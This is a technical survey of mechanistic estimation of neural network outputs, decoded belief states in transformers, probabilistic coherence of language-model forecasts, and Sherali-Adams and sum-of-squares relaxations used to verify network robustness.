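Judging estimators by accuracy alone leaves out the requirement that they be mechanistic, and the center hoped for a while that accuracy could replace that requirement. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes a conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling. The paper's measure adds up the squared errors as the budget grows. For sampling, the squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The conjecture required a finite sum, which corresponds to a logarithmic speedup. If it had been true, researchers could have looked for any method with a finite sum, without defining "mechanistic".

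They found estimators with this property for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random formula. But after about six months of work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which the researchers checked in the proof-checking language Lean. It disproves a version of the conjecture stated in terms of queries instead of computing time, so the main version is very likely false. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires estimators to match sampling.

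Even if the conjecture had been true, a finite sum would not have shown that an estimator is mechanistic. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points more evenly than random sampling does, often have a finite sum too, but they are not mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues see the result as evidence that no simple formal substitute for the principle will be found. An accuracy standard can therefore rank estimators without identifying which ones derive their estimates from a network's structure. This matters most for events too rare to appear in any sample, because nobody can measure the error directly and confidence in the estimate has to come from the reasoning behind it.

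### Trained networks

Training creates structure that low-order cumulants miss. *Competing with sampling* describes a network with one very wide hidden layer, random weights into that layer and trained weights out of it. The center does not expect cumulant propagation to work even for this network. Some output weights could make the high-order cumulants the largest, so setting those cumulants to 0 could ruin the estimate.

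Its alternative approximates the quantity just before the final activation function by a polynomial in the inputs. The coefficients of each degree form a table, and each cumulant of the polynomial is an infinite sum of products of these tables. When the hidden layer is wide enough, the explanation π can hold all the tables the estimator needs, and the center believes an explaining procedure could learn them during training. In 2025, the remaining problem was computing the infinite sum quickly enough. Brute force is sufficient if the hidden layer is vastly larger than the input, but the center had made only partial progress on less extreme sizes.

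The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks released in January 2026, shows how much work remains. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The best-studied ones are recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list, the task Wu used to test mixtures of Gaussians. The challenge is to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by sampling.

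The smallest of these has 10 parameters and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, as input. It chooses between them according to the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the input lies in. In four regions, the coefficients differ in the direction that guarantees the right answer. In the other two, they agree to within about one part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only on a sliver of inputs. The area of the sliver gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Calculating this rate took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

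This kind of analysis soon becomes impractical as networks grow:

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | over 99.99% | far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that matches sampling |

For the 432-parameter network, the researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden units do. One of them, for example, holds approximately the largest number before the latest one, or 0 if none of those is positive. The researchers also designed by hand a network of 22 hidden units that uses such quantities to reach 99 per cent accuracy. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network have denser connections, and the small errors in each approximation add up. The center said that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

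AlgZoo uses a second criterion, *surprise accounting*, which measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. For the 10-parameter network, the explanation relies on checks that amount to about 40 bits of coincidence, such as two coefficients agreeing to 11 binary digits in each of two regions. An explanation is complete if this total is no larger than the bits of selection that training applied to the weights. The center thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this test. It now focuses on squared error because that is easier to work with and closer to its intended uses, though it generally expects matching sampling to be easier than finding a complete explanation.

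### Regularities that nobody has explained

The matching sampling principle assumes that explanations exist. David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the center, questioned this in a series of posts called *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, because a network may depend on regularities nobody can explain. The objection is serious for this view because a mechanistic estimator gives an unexplained regularity no weight beyond the cases it has checked. Sampling measures the regularity whether or not anyone knows its cause, so it would be more accurate for such a network.

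Christiano and colleagues had defended the assumption in 2022 with evidence from mathematics. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. An explanation came much later. If primes and their powers together divide evenly between the two remainders, the primes themselves must favour 3, because the square of every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1. Christiano and colleagues believe that mathematicians have found informal explanations of this kind for a significant majority of well-studied regularities, including many that no one had proved. They concede that nobody has a formal definition of an explanation, which makes the claim hard to test.

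No detailed reply to Matolcsi's series seems to exist. Winer notes that the series appeared before much of what the center now considers central to its work. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) comes closest to an answer, and it separates two assumptions. Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. For a trained network, the second assumption would mean that a search comparable to training could find the explanation. The history of mathematics gives this assumption some support, but people found both the phenomena and the explanations by hand there, whereas training finds behaviour far more complex than anything mathematicians have explained.

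Regularities in the data are a separate difficulty. A network may have learned that dogs in photographs often wear collars, but analysing its weights cannot establish whether that is true of the photographs it will receive. The results on random networks avoid this problem by assuming normally distributed inputs. Winer writes that the programme still needs, among other things, a way to handle real-world inputs, which researchers often know only as a large collection of examples. Christiano includes this in the center's most ambitious goals, and estimates a chance of about 10 per cent of achieving them before AI systems make the researchers' own work obsolete.

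## Whether a network's own beliefs form an ordinary distribution

So far, this report has discussed an analyst's beliefs about a network's activations. But activations can also encode the network's own beliefs about the process that produced its data. Researchers study these beliefs by decoding them from the activations or by asking a language model for probabilities. Most of the decoded beliefs studied so far are ordinary distributions, though one instructive case is not. The probabilities that language models state often break the laws of probability, but many of these failures are so basic that a pseudo-distribution couldn't have them either.

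### Decoding a belief

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on sequences from a hidden Markov model. Such a model moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens predicts best by keeping a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities is the *belief state*. If η is the current belief, written as a row, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another while emitting x, Bayes' rule gives

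η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones and the denominator is the probability of seeing x.

One of their example processes emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Suppose an observer starts with no idea of the position in this cycle and sees a 0. With probability 2/3 this was the fixed 0 and the next token is 1, and with probability 1/3 it was the random bit and the next token is 0. If a second 0 appears, the observer knows the token after it will be 1.

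For the main experiment, the researchers used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, so each belief consists of three probabilities and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points an observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers used linear regression to fit a single linear map, plus a constant, from the 64 activations in the transformer's final layer to the three probabilities. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the fitted map sent everything to the centre of the triangle.

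A network could pass this test by encoding only its next-token prediction. Results from a second process, in which many of the 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction, rule this out. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found similar results in six open language models that nobody had trained on such data. They prompted the models with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models. In the best layer, R² ranged from 0.83 to 0.99, and moving the activations towards a different belief also moved the predictions towards that belief. They chose processes that the models could predict well, and warn that some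 other feature might make the beliefs decodable.

There is much less evidence from ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) points out that in the original experiments the hidden process determined the whole toy language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports finding 13 groups of features with a suitable shape in the language model Gemma-2-9B, but calls the result preliminary.

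These experiments also couldn't easily have discovered a pseudo-distribution, because their regression targets were ordinary distributions. When the targets satisfy a linear equation, the predictions of a least-squares regression with a constant term satisfy it too, so the decoded probabilities add up to 1 whatever the network's activations are. The regression doesn't force them to be non-negative.

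When a process has several hidden parts, a network could save space by storing a separate belief about each part instead of a joint belief about all of them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) compares these two options. For ten parts with three states each, separate beliefs take 20 numbers and a general joint distribution takes 59,048. Separate beliefs can lose information about how the parts are related, but their product is always a real joint distribution that fits them. The inconsistency in the triangle of unequal signs arises only with beliefs about overlapping pairs.

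### Halfway through an update

Bayes' rule takes the tokens one at a time, while attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens, handles them in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how small transformers trained on Mess3 get around this. If S is the current hidden state, attention computes approximately

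P(S) + Σₛ [P(S | token s) − P(S)].

One component of the network starts from the probabilities before any token and adds a correction for each token, calculated independently of the other tokens. The next component, a multilayer perceptron, transforms the result into something close to the full Bayesian belief.

In Mess3, let x be the probability of moving to each of the other two states. Each further step multiplies the correction from a token by 1 − 3x, which shrinks it. If x is above 1/3, this factor is negative, so the corrections alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so a transformer with one attention head learned an incomplete version of the belief geometry, while one with two heads learned the predicted solution.

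Adding up separate corrections can push entries above 1 or below 0. Suppose x is 0.05 and each state emits its own most likely token 60 per cent of the time and each of the other two 20 per cent. After four copies of the same token, the formula gives the three states 1.18, −0.09 and −0.09, while Bayes' rule gives 0.92, 0.04 and 0.04. This calculation is inferred from the formula; Piotrowski and colleagues show only that the entries add up to 1. In their main illustration x is 0.15, and no entry can fall below about 0.04.

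Such a list isn't a pseudo-distribution, because it has negative entries and even the lowest level of Sherali-Adams requires a real distribution over each single variable. Here, the hidden state is a single variable. The list is more like the output of cumulant propagation, an incoherent estimate that is useful because it is close enough for a later step to correct.

### States that are not distributions over causes

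Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, studied processes for which the most compact belief isn't a distribution over hidden states at all. They kept the update rule above but allowed negative entries in η and in the tables. The remaining requirement is that no sequence of tokens gets a negative probability:

ηT⁽ˣ¹⁾T⁽ˣ²⁾⋯T⁽ˣⁿ⁾**1** ≥ 0.

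Their Bloch Walk process has four tokens, and its belief is a point (b, c) in a disc of radius 1. With the settings they used, the next-token probabilities are

P(0) = 0.25 + 0.069c,  P(1) = 0.25 − 0.069c,

P(2) = 0.25 + 0.069b,  P(3) = 0.25 − 0.069b.

An observer starts at the centre, where all four tokens are equally likely. Seeing a 0 moves c to 0.27, which raises the chance of another 0 to 0.269. Neither b nor c is a probability, and both can be negative.

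The representation is called "quantum" because the disc is a slice through the possible states of a single quantum bit, although the data and the network are both classical. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate this process exactly. The "post-quantum" example, the Moon process, comes from *Quantum theory in finite dimension cannot explain every general process* (2022). Three numbers are enough to track it, but no finite hidden Markov model or finite quantum model can generate it.

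Small transformers and recurrent networks trained on these processes encoded the compact states. Riechers and colleagues compared the angles between pairs of decoded beliefs with the angles predicted by theory, and found R² values of 0.99 to 1.00. For a classical approximation that uses only the last three tokens, R² was 0.42 to 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process. This is evidence that the networks encode the compact state rather than this classical approximation, but it doesn't show that classical probability can't describe what they learned. The training sequences were only eight tokens long, so a hidden Markov model with a separate state for every possible context could match them exactly.

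A point in the disc can be written as a signed belief over three hidden states placed 120 degrees apart on the rim. The centre gives each state a weight of 1/3, but the point on the rim opposite one state gives that state −1/3 and the other two 2/3 each. Every point in the disc still gives every sequence of tokens a valid probability, so no prediction reveals the negative weight. The negative weights of a pseudo-distribution are hidden in much the same way.

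The two cases differ in whether a real distribution could produce the same observations. *Negative Probabilities, Fine's Theorem and Linear Positivity* (2012) calls a signed distribution "viable" if some real distribution has the same non-negative marginals. The all-different belief about the triangle isn't viable, but the states that Riechers and colleagues found are, because the observations are token sequences, and the researchers drew the training data from a real joint distribution over those sequences. Only the hidden causes lack a finite real joint distribution.

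The tests for a pseudo-distribution stop at a fixed degree, whereas the models with negative entries must give valid probabilities to sequences of every length. *Expressiveness and Learning of Hidden Quantum Markov Models* (2019) reports that this requirement is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can check it for every candidate model. A candidate could therefore pass every test on short sequences and still give a negative probability to a longer one, which would make it much more like a pseudo-distribution. A trained network can't show this fault in its output, because its last step converts scores into positive probabilities.

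### Probabilities that language models state

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked language models for the probabilities of logically related events, one question at a time. They used ten checks, each involving at most four questions. A set of answers failed if someone betting against it could guarantee a profit of at least 0.01 on their scale, about what one gets from giving an event 50 per cent and its opposite 60 per cent. These are some of the failure rates for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024:

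| Check | Requirement | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no more likely than Q | 27% | 18% |
| And/or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 65% | 57% |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 41% | 66% |

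The negation and paraphrase checks each involve only one underlying proposition, and any pseudo-distribution would pass them. So this model's answers failed level-1 Sherali-Adams tests more than half the time. Adjusting forecasts to satisfy one check didn't reliably improve results on the others. Training may help more. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes reduced violations on the same benchmark.

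A local check can miss a failure that involves many answers together. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested whole sets of answers at once. They asked 15 models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges, then used a linear program to find the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee. The whole set could be made coherent by changing each answer by at most this amount, and no smaller limit would suffice. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.002 for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.199 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2.

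The further experiments used GPT-OSS-120B. Adding joint questions about two stocks raised the guaranteed profit by about 0.0024, and adding questions that linked several days also raised it. Some irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent, made the answers much less coherent. Asking for all 14 one-day probabilities in a single prompt removed nearly all the incoherence. The separate answers are therefore hard to treat as readings of one fixed set of beliefs.

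These results don't show whether the answers are consistent locally but not jointly. All the questions about one stock on one day concern a single variable, and the two-stock questions concern two, so level 2 of Sherali-Adams already covers them all. The questions about three or four days could reveal a gap, because they include whether the stock rises or falls between each pair of days, which has the same structure as the triangle. But Andrews and Sarkar report only the total incoherence, not the part that local tests would miss.

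*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) comes closest to addressing this question. It considers bettors who can combine at most k related propositions, and shows that forecasts that give none of them a guaranteed profit lie in a local relaxation of the Sherali-Adams kind. It cites pseudo-distributions as a forerunner. In four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the median guaranteed profit on the main tests was at most 0.024. However, when the same proposition appeared in two question formats, one Russian and one English, the average profit was between 0.021 and 0.151.

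Some of the apparent coherence was also uninformative, because the 7-billion-parameter model gave nearly every proposition a probability close to 0 or 1, which makes many of the tests easy to pass. The experiments measured violations among two or three propositions but didn't compare them with violations of the full joint distribution.

Researchers who borrow methods from quantum physics have looked for joint failure directly, calling a set of local distributions *contextual* if no global distribution explains it. *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models* (2024) applied this idea to probabilities from BERT, an older model that predicts missing words. Of about 52 million examples, 77,118 (0.15 per cent) were contextual by the definition closest to Sherali-Adams, and about 71 per cent by another. Sherali-Adams requires local distributions to agree where they overlap, but *On the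 Quantum-like Contextuality of Ambiguous Phrases* (2021) notes that distributions taken from language often don't. *A Model of Anaphoric Ambiguities using Sheaf Theoretic Quantum-like Contextuality and BERT* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2022) used a criterion that tolerates such disagreement. BERT's probabilities for words in constructed sentences also differ from beliefs about a fixed set of facts.

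### A test that nobody seems to have run

No published study seems to have fitted a Sherali-Adams or sum-of-squares object to a network's stated or decoded beliefs and compared the fit with that of a real distribution. The smallest version needs three yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model gives each "yes" a probability of 50 per cent, and also states how likely each pair of answers is to differ:

| Chance that each pair differs | Level-2 Sherali-Adams | Degree-2 sum-of-squares | Real distribution |
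|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | passes | passes | exists |
| 70% | passes | passes | none |
| 90% | passes | fails | none |

A bettor could exploit the 70 per cent forecasts by selling a bet on each of the three pairs for 0.70, with each bet paying 1 if that pair differs. The bettor would collect 2.10 and pay out at most 2, because at most two pairs can differ.

With ten yes-or-no questions, researchers could ask a model for every single and pairwise probability, then measure how far its answers are from the nearest real distribution and from the nearest pseudo-distribution. Finding the nearest real distribution takes a linear program over only 1,024 combinations of answers. The extra distance to the real distribution would measure the joint inconsistency that the weaker pseudo-distribution tests miss. But every real distribution is also a pseudo-distribution, so the pseudo-distributions always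 fit at least as well, and noise alone could produce a gap. Researchers could therefore add as much random noise to coherent forecasts as the model's repeated answers show, and check whether the model's gap is larger than the gap in those noisy forecasts.

To test whether decoded beliefs form an ordinary distribution, researchers could train a network on a process with several related hidden variables and decode a table of probabilities for each pair. If they used the same activations and least squares for every table, the tables would automatically agree on shared variables, for the same reason that decoded probabilities add up to 1. They would therefore need to check whether any entries were negative and whether one joint distribution fitted all the tables.

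The most important choice in a test would be the process that generates the data. Barak's argument for pseudo-distributions applies when the exact answer is too hard to compute, so a fair test would use data whose hidden causes are that hard to infer. Mess3 has three hidden states, and an exact update takes a handful of multiplications, so there is little reason to expect a network trained on it to represent anything other than the true distribution.

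## How tightly low-level relaxations constrain a deep network

The three ways of describing an analyst's beliefs about activations start to give different numbers once a network has several layers. A chain of three units is enough to show this. The input x is a standard normal, and each unit squares the number it receives:

a = x²,  b = a²,  c = b².

The input x is standard normal and the output c equals x⁸, so the true mean of c is 105. Suppose the analyst knows only the first four moments of x (the averages of x, x², x³ and x⁴), which are 0, 1, 0 and 3.

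The degree-2 sum-of-squares relaxation fixes the mean of b at 3, because b = x⁴. It constrains c only by requiring the mean of b² to be at least the square of the mean of b, so the mean of c must be at least 9. A pseudo-distribution in which b is always 3 satisfies every degree-2 constraint and attains this minimum.

Covariance propagation replaces the distribution after each layer with a Gaussian and gives a single number for the mean of c. It correctly computes that a has mean 1 and variance 2. It then treats a as Gaussian and computes that b has mean 3 and variance 16, but the true variance of b is 96. Its estimate for the mean of c is therefore 3² + 16 = 25.

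No real distribution with these four moments gives 25. The proof is one identity:

x²(x² − 3)²(x² + 6) = x⁸ − 27x⁴ + 54x².

The left side is never negative, since it equals the square of x²(x² − 3) plus six times the square of x(x² − 3). Averaging the right side gives E[x⁸] − 81 + 54, so the mean of x⁸ must be at least 27. This is a sum-of-squares proof of degree 8, so every pseudo-expectation of that degree must satisfy the bound. An estimate of 25 for the mean of x⁸ would give the left side an average of −2.

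The proof can't give 105 because it uses only the four moments, which other distributions share. A variable that is 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each, has the same four moments, and its eighth moment is exactly 27. The eighth moment has no upper limit, because rare enormous values can raise it, as they raised the sixth in the maximum entropy example. If the analyst also knows that the sixth moment is 15, the minimum rises to 81. To get 105, the analyst has to know the eighth moment itself or know that the input is exactly normal.

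Raising the estimate from 25 to 27 removes the contradiction but barely improves accuracy. The true value is 105, so the error falls only from 80 to 78. Plain sampling reaches a typical error of 80 after about 315 runs.

### Degree and depth

In powers of the input, each further squaring doubles the degree of the output, and a proof about the output needs at least that degree. The gaps between the answers also widen quickly:

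| Squarings | Degree in x | Degree-2 sum-of-squares | Covariance propagation | Real distributions with the same four moments | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | at least 9 | 25 | at least 27 | 105 |
| 4 | 16 | at least 81 | 1,713 | at least 2,187 | 2,027,025 |

A high degree takes little computation with one input, but with 100 inputs the moment matrix has about 4.6 million rows at degree 8 and about 350 billion at degree 16.

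Much of this growth disappears if the analyst gives every activation a variable of its own, as Raghunathan and colleagues did for ReLU networks. The proof of 27 then becomes

c − 27b + 54a = (b − 3a)² + 6(xa − 3x)²,

which has degree 4. One can check that degree 4 also gives the best possible minimum for longer chains, by applying the same kind of inequality to one layer after another. The doubling then affects only the information about the input. To fix the mean exactly after L squarings, the analyst needs the input's moment of order 2^L, or some rule that generates it. Ten squarings would take the 1,024th moment.

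### When local beliefs fit together

The chain is a favourable case because each activation depends only on the one before it. Suppose the analyst has a real distribution for the pair (x, a) and another for (a, b), and both give a the same distribution. They can be glued together:

P(x, a, b) = P(x, a) P(a, b) / P(a).

This makes x and b independent once a is known and reproduces both pairwise distributions. Adding (b, c) in the same way completes the chain. Level-2 Sherali-Adams would therefore give the correct minimum of 27 for any real distribution, if one could store its tables for continuous variables.

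A theorem by Nikolai Vorob'ev states when this always works. According to *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021), he announced it in 1959 and proved it in 1962. It applies if the sets of variables can be listed so that the variables each new set shares with all the earlier ones lie inside a single earlier set. *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (2016) proves it by gluing on one set at a time. The three pairs in the triangle of unequal signs fail the condition because whichever pair comes last shares both of its variables with the earlier pairs, but neither earlier pair contains both.

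The condition is also necessary. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) shows that when it fails, some collection of distributions agrees on every overlap but has no joint distribution. *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility* (2018) states the theorem in terms of chordal graphs, which also made the matrix completion problem easy. If the graph of jointly known variables is chordal, distributions on its cliques that agree on every overlap always extend to a joint distribution.

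*Treewidth* measures how far a graph is from this easy case. If we add edges to make the graph chordal, keeping the largest clique as small as possible, the treewidth is the size of that clique minus one. A tree has treewidth 1 and a triangle has treewidth 2. For variables with finitely many values, Sherali-Adams is exact at level treewidth + 1, which is why the triangle needed level 3. *LP approximations to mixed-integer polynomial optimization problems* (2015) reviews several versions of this result.

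*The complexity of general-valued CSPs seen from the other side* (2017) proves a converse for problems whose objective is a sum of functions of a few variables each. Level k gives the exact optimum for every choice of those functions only if a variant of the treewidth is at most k − 1 and the overlaps between the functions are small enough. A lower level may still be exact for a particular choice of functions, and so perhaps for a particular set of weights.

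Dense layers have a very large treewidth. If a layer of 100 units is fully connected to a second layer of 100, which is fully connected to a third, the first two layers form a clique of 200 variables. The theorem then guarantees consistency only at level 200. Even with on/off variables, one table at that level would have about 10^60 entries. Splitting each weighted sum into a chain of partial sums makes the individual constraints small, but the treewidth remains at least 100. Applying these theorems to neural networks is an inference, since they were developed for other problems. The theorems show that a low level comes with no guarantee, but they don't show how large its errors are on networks that people actually train.

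### Relaxing one unit at a time

The best evidence on how tightly low-level relaxations constrain a deep network comes from robustness verification, where researchers have run relaxations on trained networks and compared the results with attacks and exact searches. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that a relaxation's certificates are reliable, but that it will fail to certify some robust images.

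The simplest common method relaxes each ReLU separately. If its weighted sum x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

These conditions describe a triangle around the bent graph of the ReLU. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) identifies this "triangle relaxation" with level 0, the lowest level, of a Sherali-Adams hierarchy. This level gives each unit an extra variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, then lets that variable take values in between.

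A function of one input shows what this loses. On the interval from −1 to 1, let

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1/2) − ReLU(x − 1/2).

The maximum of f is 1, which it reaches at x = 1/2 and keeps for larger x. At x = 1/2, the triangle for the first unit allows outputs up to 3/4 × (x + 1) = 1.125, though the true output is 1. The triangle for the second unit allows 0, which is the true output. The relaxation has no constraint on the two units together that rules out this pair of outputs, so it gives f a maximum of 1.125.

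It was possible that such bounds were loose only because verifiers solved the relaxed problem approximately, to save time. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested this by solving it exactly. They needed separate linear programs for every unit, and the experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. These are some of their results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units that classify handwritten digits:

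| Training method | Largest change per pixel | Errors found by an attack | Upper limit from exact search (one-hour cap) | Upper limit from best single-unit relaxation | Upper limit from fast approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To suit the relaxation | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

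Solving the relaxation exactly helped a little, but most of the gap remained. Salman and colleagues called this limit a "convex relaxation barrier". In a smaller test on ten digit images, the smallest successful attack on networks not trained for the relaxation was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change the relaxation could certify as safe.

They list several causes of the looseness. The relaxation encloses a layer's weighted sums in a box, which discards the correlations between them. Bounds for one layer depend on bounds for earlier layers, so errors build up with depth. Each ReLU that could be either on or off adds its own error. The last row of the table shows that training can avoid much of this, so tightness depends on the weights as well as the architecture. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a way past the original barrier that still treats one unit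 at a time, but relaxes each unit as a function of all its inputs instead of only their weighted sum, as the triangle relaxation does.

### Semidefinite relaxations

The semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues keeps the averages of products, so it can represent how units vary together, but it isn't better on every network. For the function f above, its basic form allows a maximum of about 1.16, a looser bound than the triangles give. It reaches this value by giving x a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1. Raghunathan and colleagues observe that the linear relaxation is tighter for a single unit, but that the semidefinite one can be tighter for several.

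Their two-unit example maximises ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) when each input lies between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 2. One can calculate that the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3 and the semidefinite relaxation gives about 2.41. The semidefinite bound is tighter because, under that relaxation, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can't both have a mean square as large as 4.

The gap between the linear and semidefinite bounds grows with the size of the network. For one hidden layer of n units with n inputs and random weights of +1 or −1, they proved that the linear bound on the sum of the outputs is at least n²/2, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times n^1.5. Random inputs of +1 and −1 already produce sums of order n^1.5, so the semidefinite bound grows at the same rate as the true maximum.

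They also tested 1,000 digit images on each of three networks, none of them trained with this relaxation, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1:

| Network | Errors found by an attack | Not certified, semidefinite | Not certified, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to have small gradients | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| Trained to suit the linear relaxation | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| Three hidden layers, trained on attacked images | 9% | 18% | 100% |

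For the third network, the linear relaxation certified none of the images, and the semidefinite one certified 82 per cent. The semidefinite relaxation needed added upper and lower bounds on the hidden activations to do this. Without them, it failed to certify more than 90 per cent of the images. It took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program.

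A relaxation can also use the fact that a product of two non-negative quantities is non-negative. For the function f, let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of the two units, and let n₁ and n₂ be the amounts by which those outputs exceed the weighted sums, so that n₁ = y₁ − (x + 1/2) and n₂ = y₂ − (x − 1/2). All four are non-negative, and the ReLU equations make y₁n₁ and y₂n₂ zero. It follows that

1 − f = (n₁ − n₂)² + y₁n₂ + y₂n₁.

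Every term on the right is non-negative, so f is at most 1, which is the exact maximum. The proof has only degree 2, but it multiplies constraints on one unit by constraints on the other. This identity comes from direct calculation rather than the verification literature, but *(DNN)^2* applies the same principle to whole networks. Its relaxation requires the moment matrix to be positive semidefinite with non-negative entries. This is the lowest level of a sum-of-squares hierarchy built on an exact description of the network. On small networks, the relaxation is tighter than that of Raghunathan and colleagues and often exact.

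Results that guarantee exactness still cover mostly shallow networks. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) derives conditions for exactness for a single unit and for single-layer networks. When the inputs lie in a box and the weight matrix is diagonal, the layer reduces to separate single units. Later work by Azuma and colleagues considers degree-4 relaxations for one-layer networks in which units share inputs only in pairs, which makes them much sparser than a dense layer.

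Depth also causes numerical problems. Standard semidefinite solvers work best when some allowed matrix satisfies all the inequalities with room to spare, a property called strict feasibility. Ueda, Kobayashi and Sato (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, found by theory and experiment that strict feasibility is likely to fail for deeper networks, and tested five ways to repair the problem. For example, if a unit is off for every input in the box and its limits force its activation to be 0, its row in the moment matrix contains only zeros. Every allowed matrix then has an eigenvalue of 0, so none is strictly feasible.

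### Bounds on how fast the output can change

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest rate at which its output can change with its input. A bound on this constant can certify many images at once, because a small change to an image can't move a slowly changing score across a decision boundary. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2020) bounded the constant with the sum-of-squares hierarchy.

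They first had to describe the slope v of a ReLU by polynomials. The slope is 1 when the weighted sum x is positive and 0 when it is negative, which gives

v(v − 1) = 0,  (v − 1/2)x ≥ 0.

Calculating the rate of change of the whole network means multiplying together one such slope from each hidden layer on a path and a variable for the direction of the change. With m hidden layers, the polynomial to maximise therefore has degree m + 1, which grows much more slowly with depth than the degree for repeated squaring. For two or more hidden layers, a degree-2 moment matrix doesn't contain all the averages the problem needs.

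Chen and colleagues considered a sparse version of the hierarchy that uses small groups of variables satisfying Vorob'ev's ordering condition. But each unit depends on the whole input, so with 1,000 inputs every group contains about 1,000 variables. At degree 4, each group's matrix would have about half a million rows. They concluded that this was impractical and instead used degree 4 on very small groups and degree 2 on all the variables together.

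On a trained digit classifier with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, the compromise gave an upper bound of 14.56 for one output, compared with 17.85 for plain degree 2. Sampling the slope at 50,000 random points gave a lower bound of 9.69, so the compromise's bound was at most about 1.5 times the true constant. The compromise took about 3.4 hours to run, and plain degree 2 took 48 minutes. A rival linear method, which multiplies constraints together as Sherali-Adams does, ran out of memory.

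The bounds were looser with a second hidden layer. For a random, fully connected network with one hidden layer of 80 units, the semidefinite bound was 2.68 and the largest sampled slope was 1.86. For one with hidden layers of 40 and 10 units, they were 2.05 and 0.62. Part of this larger gap may come from the method, since Chen and colleagues used only the lower order of their hierarchy on the second network. The true gaps may also be smaller than these, because randomly sampled points can miss the steepest slope.

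### Considering several units together

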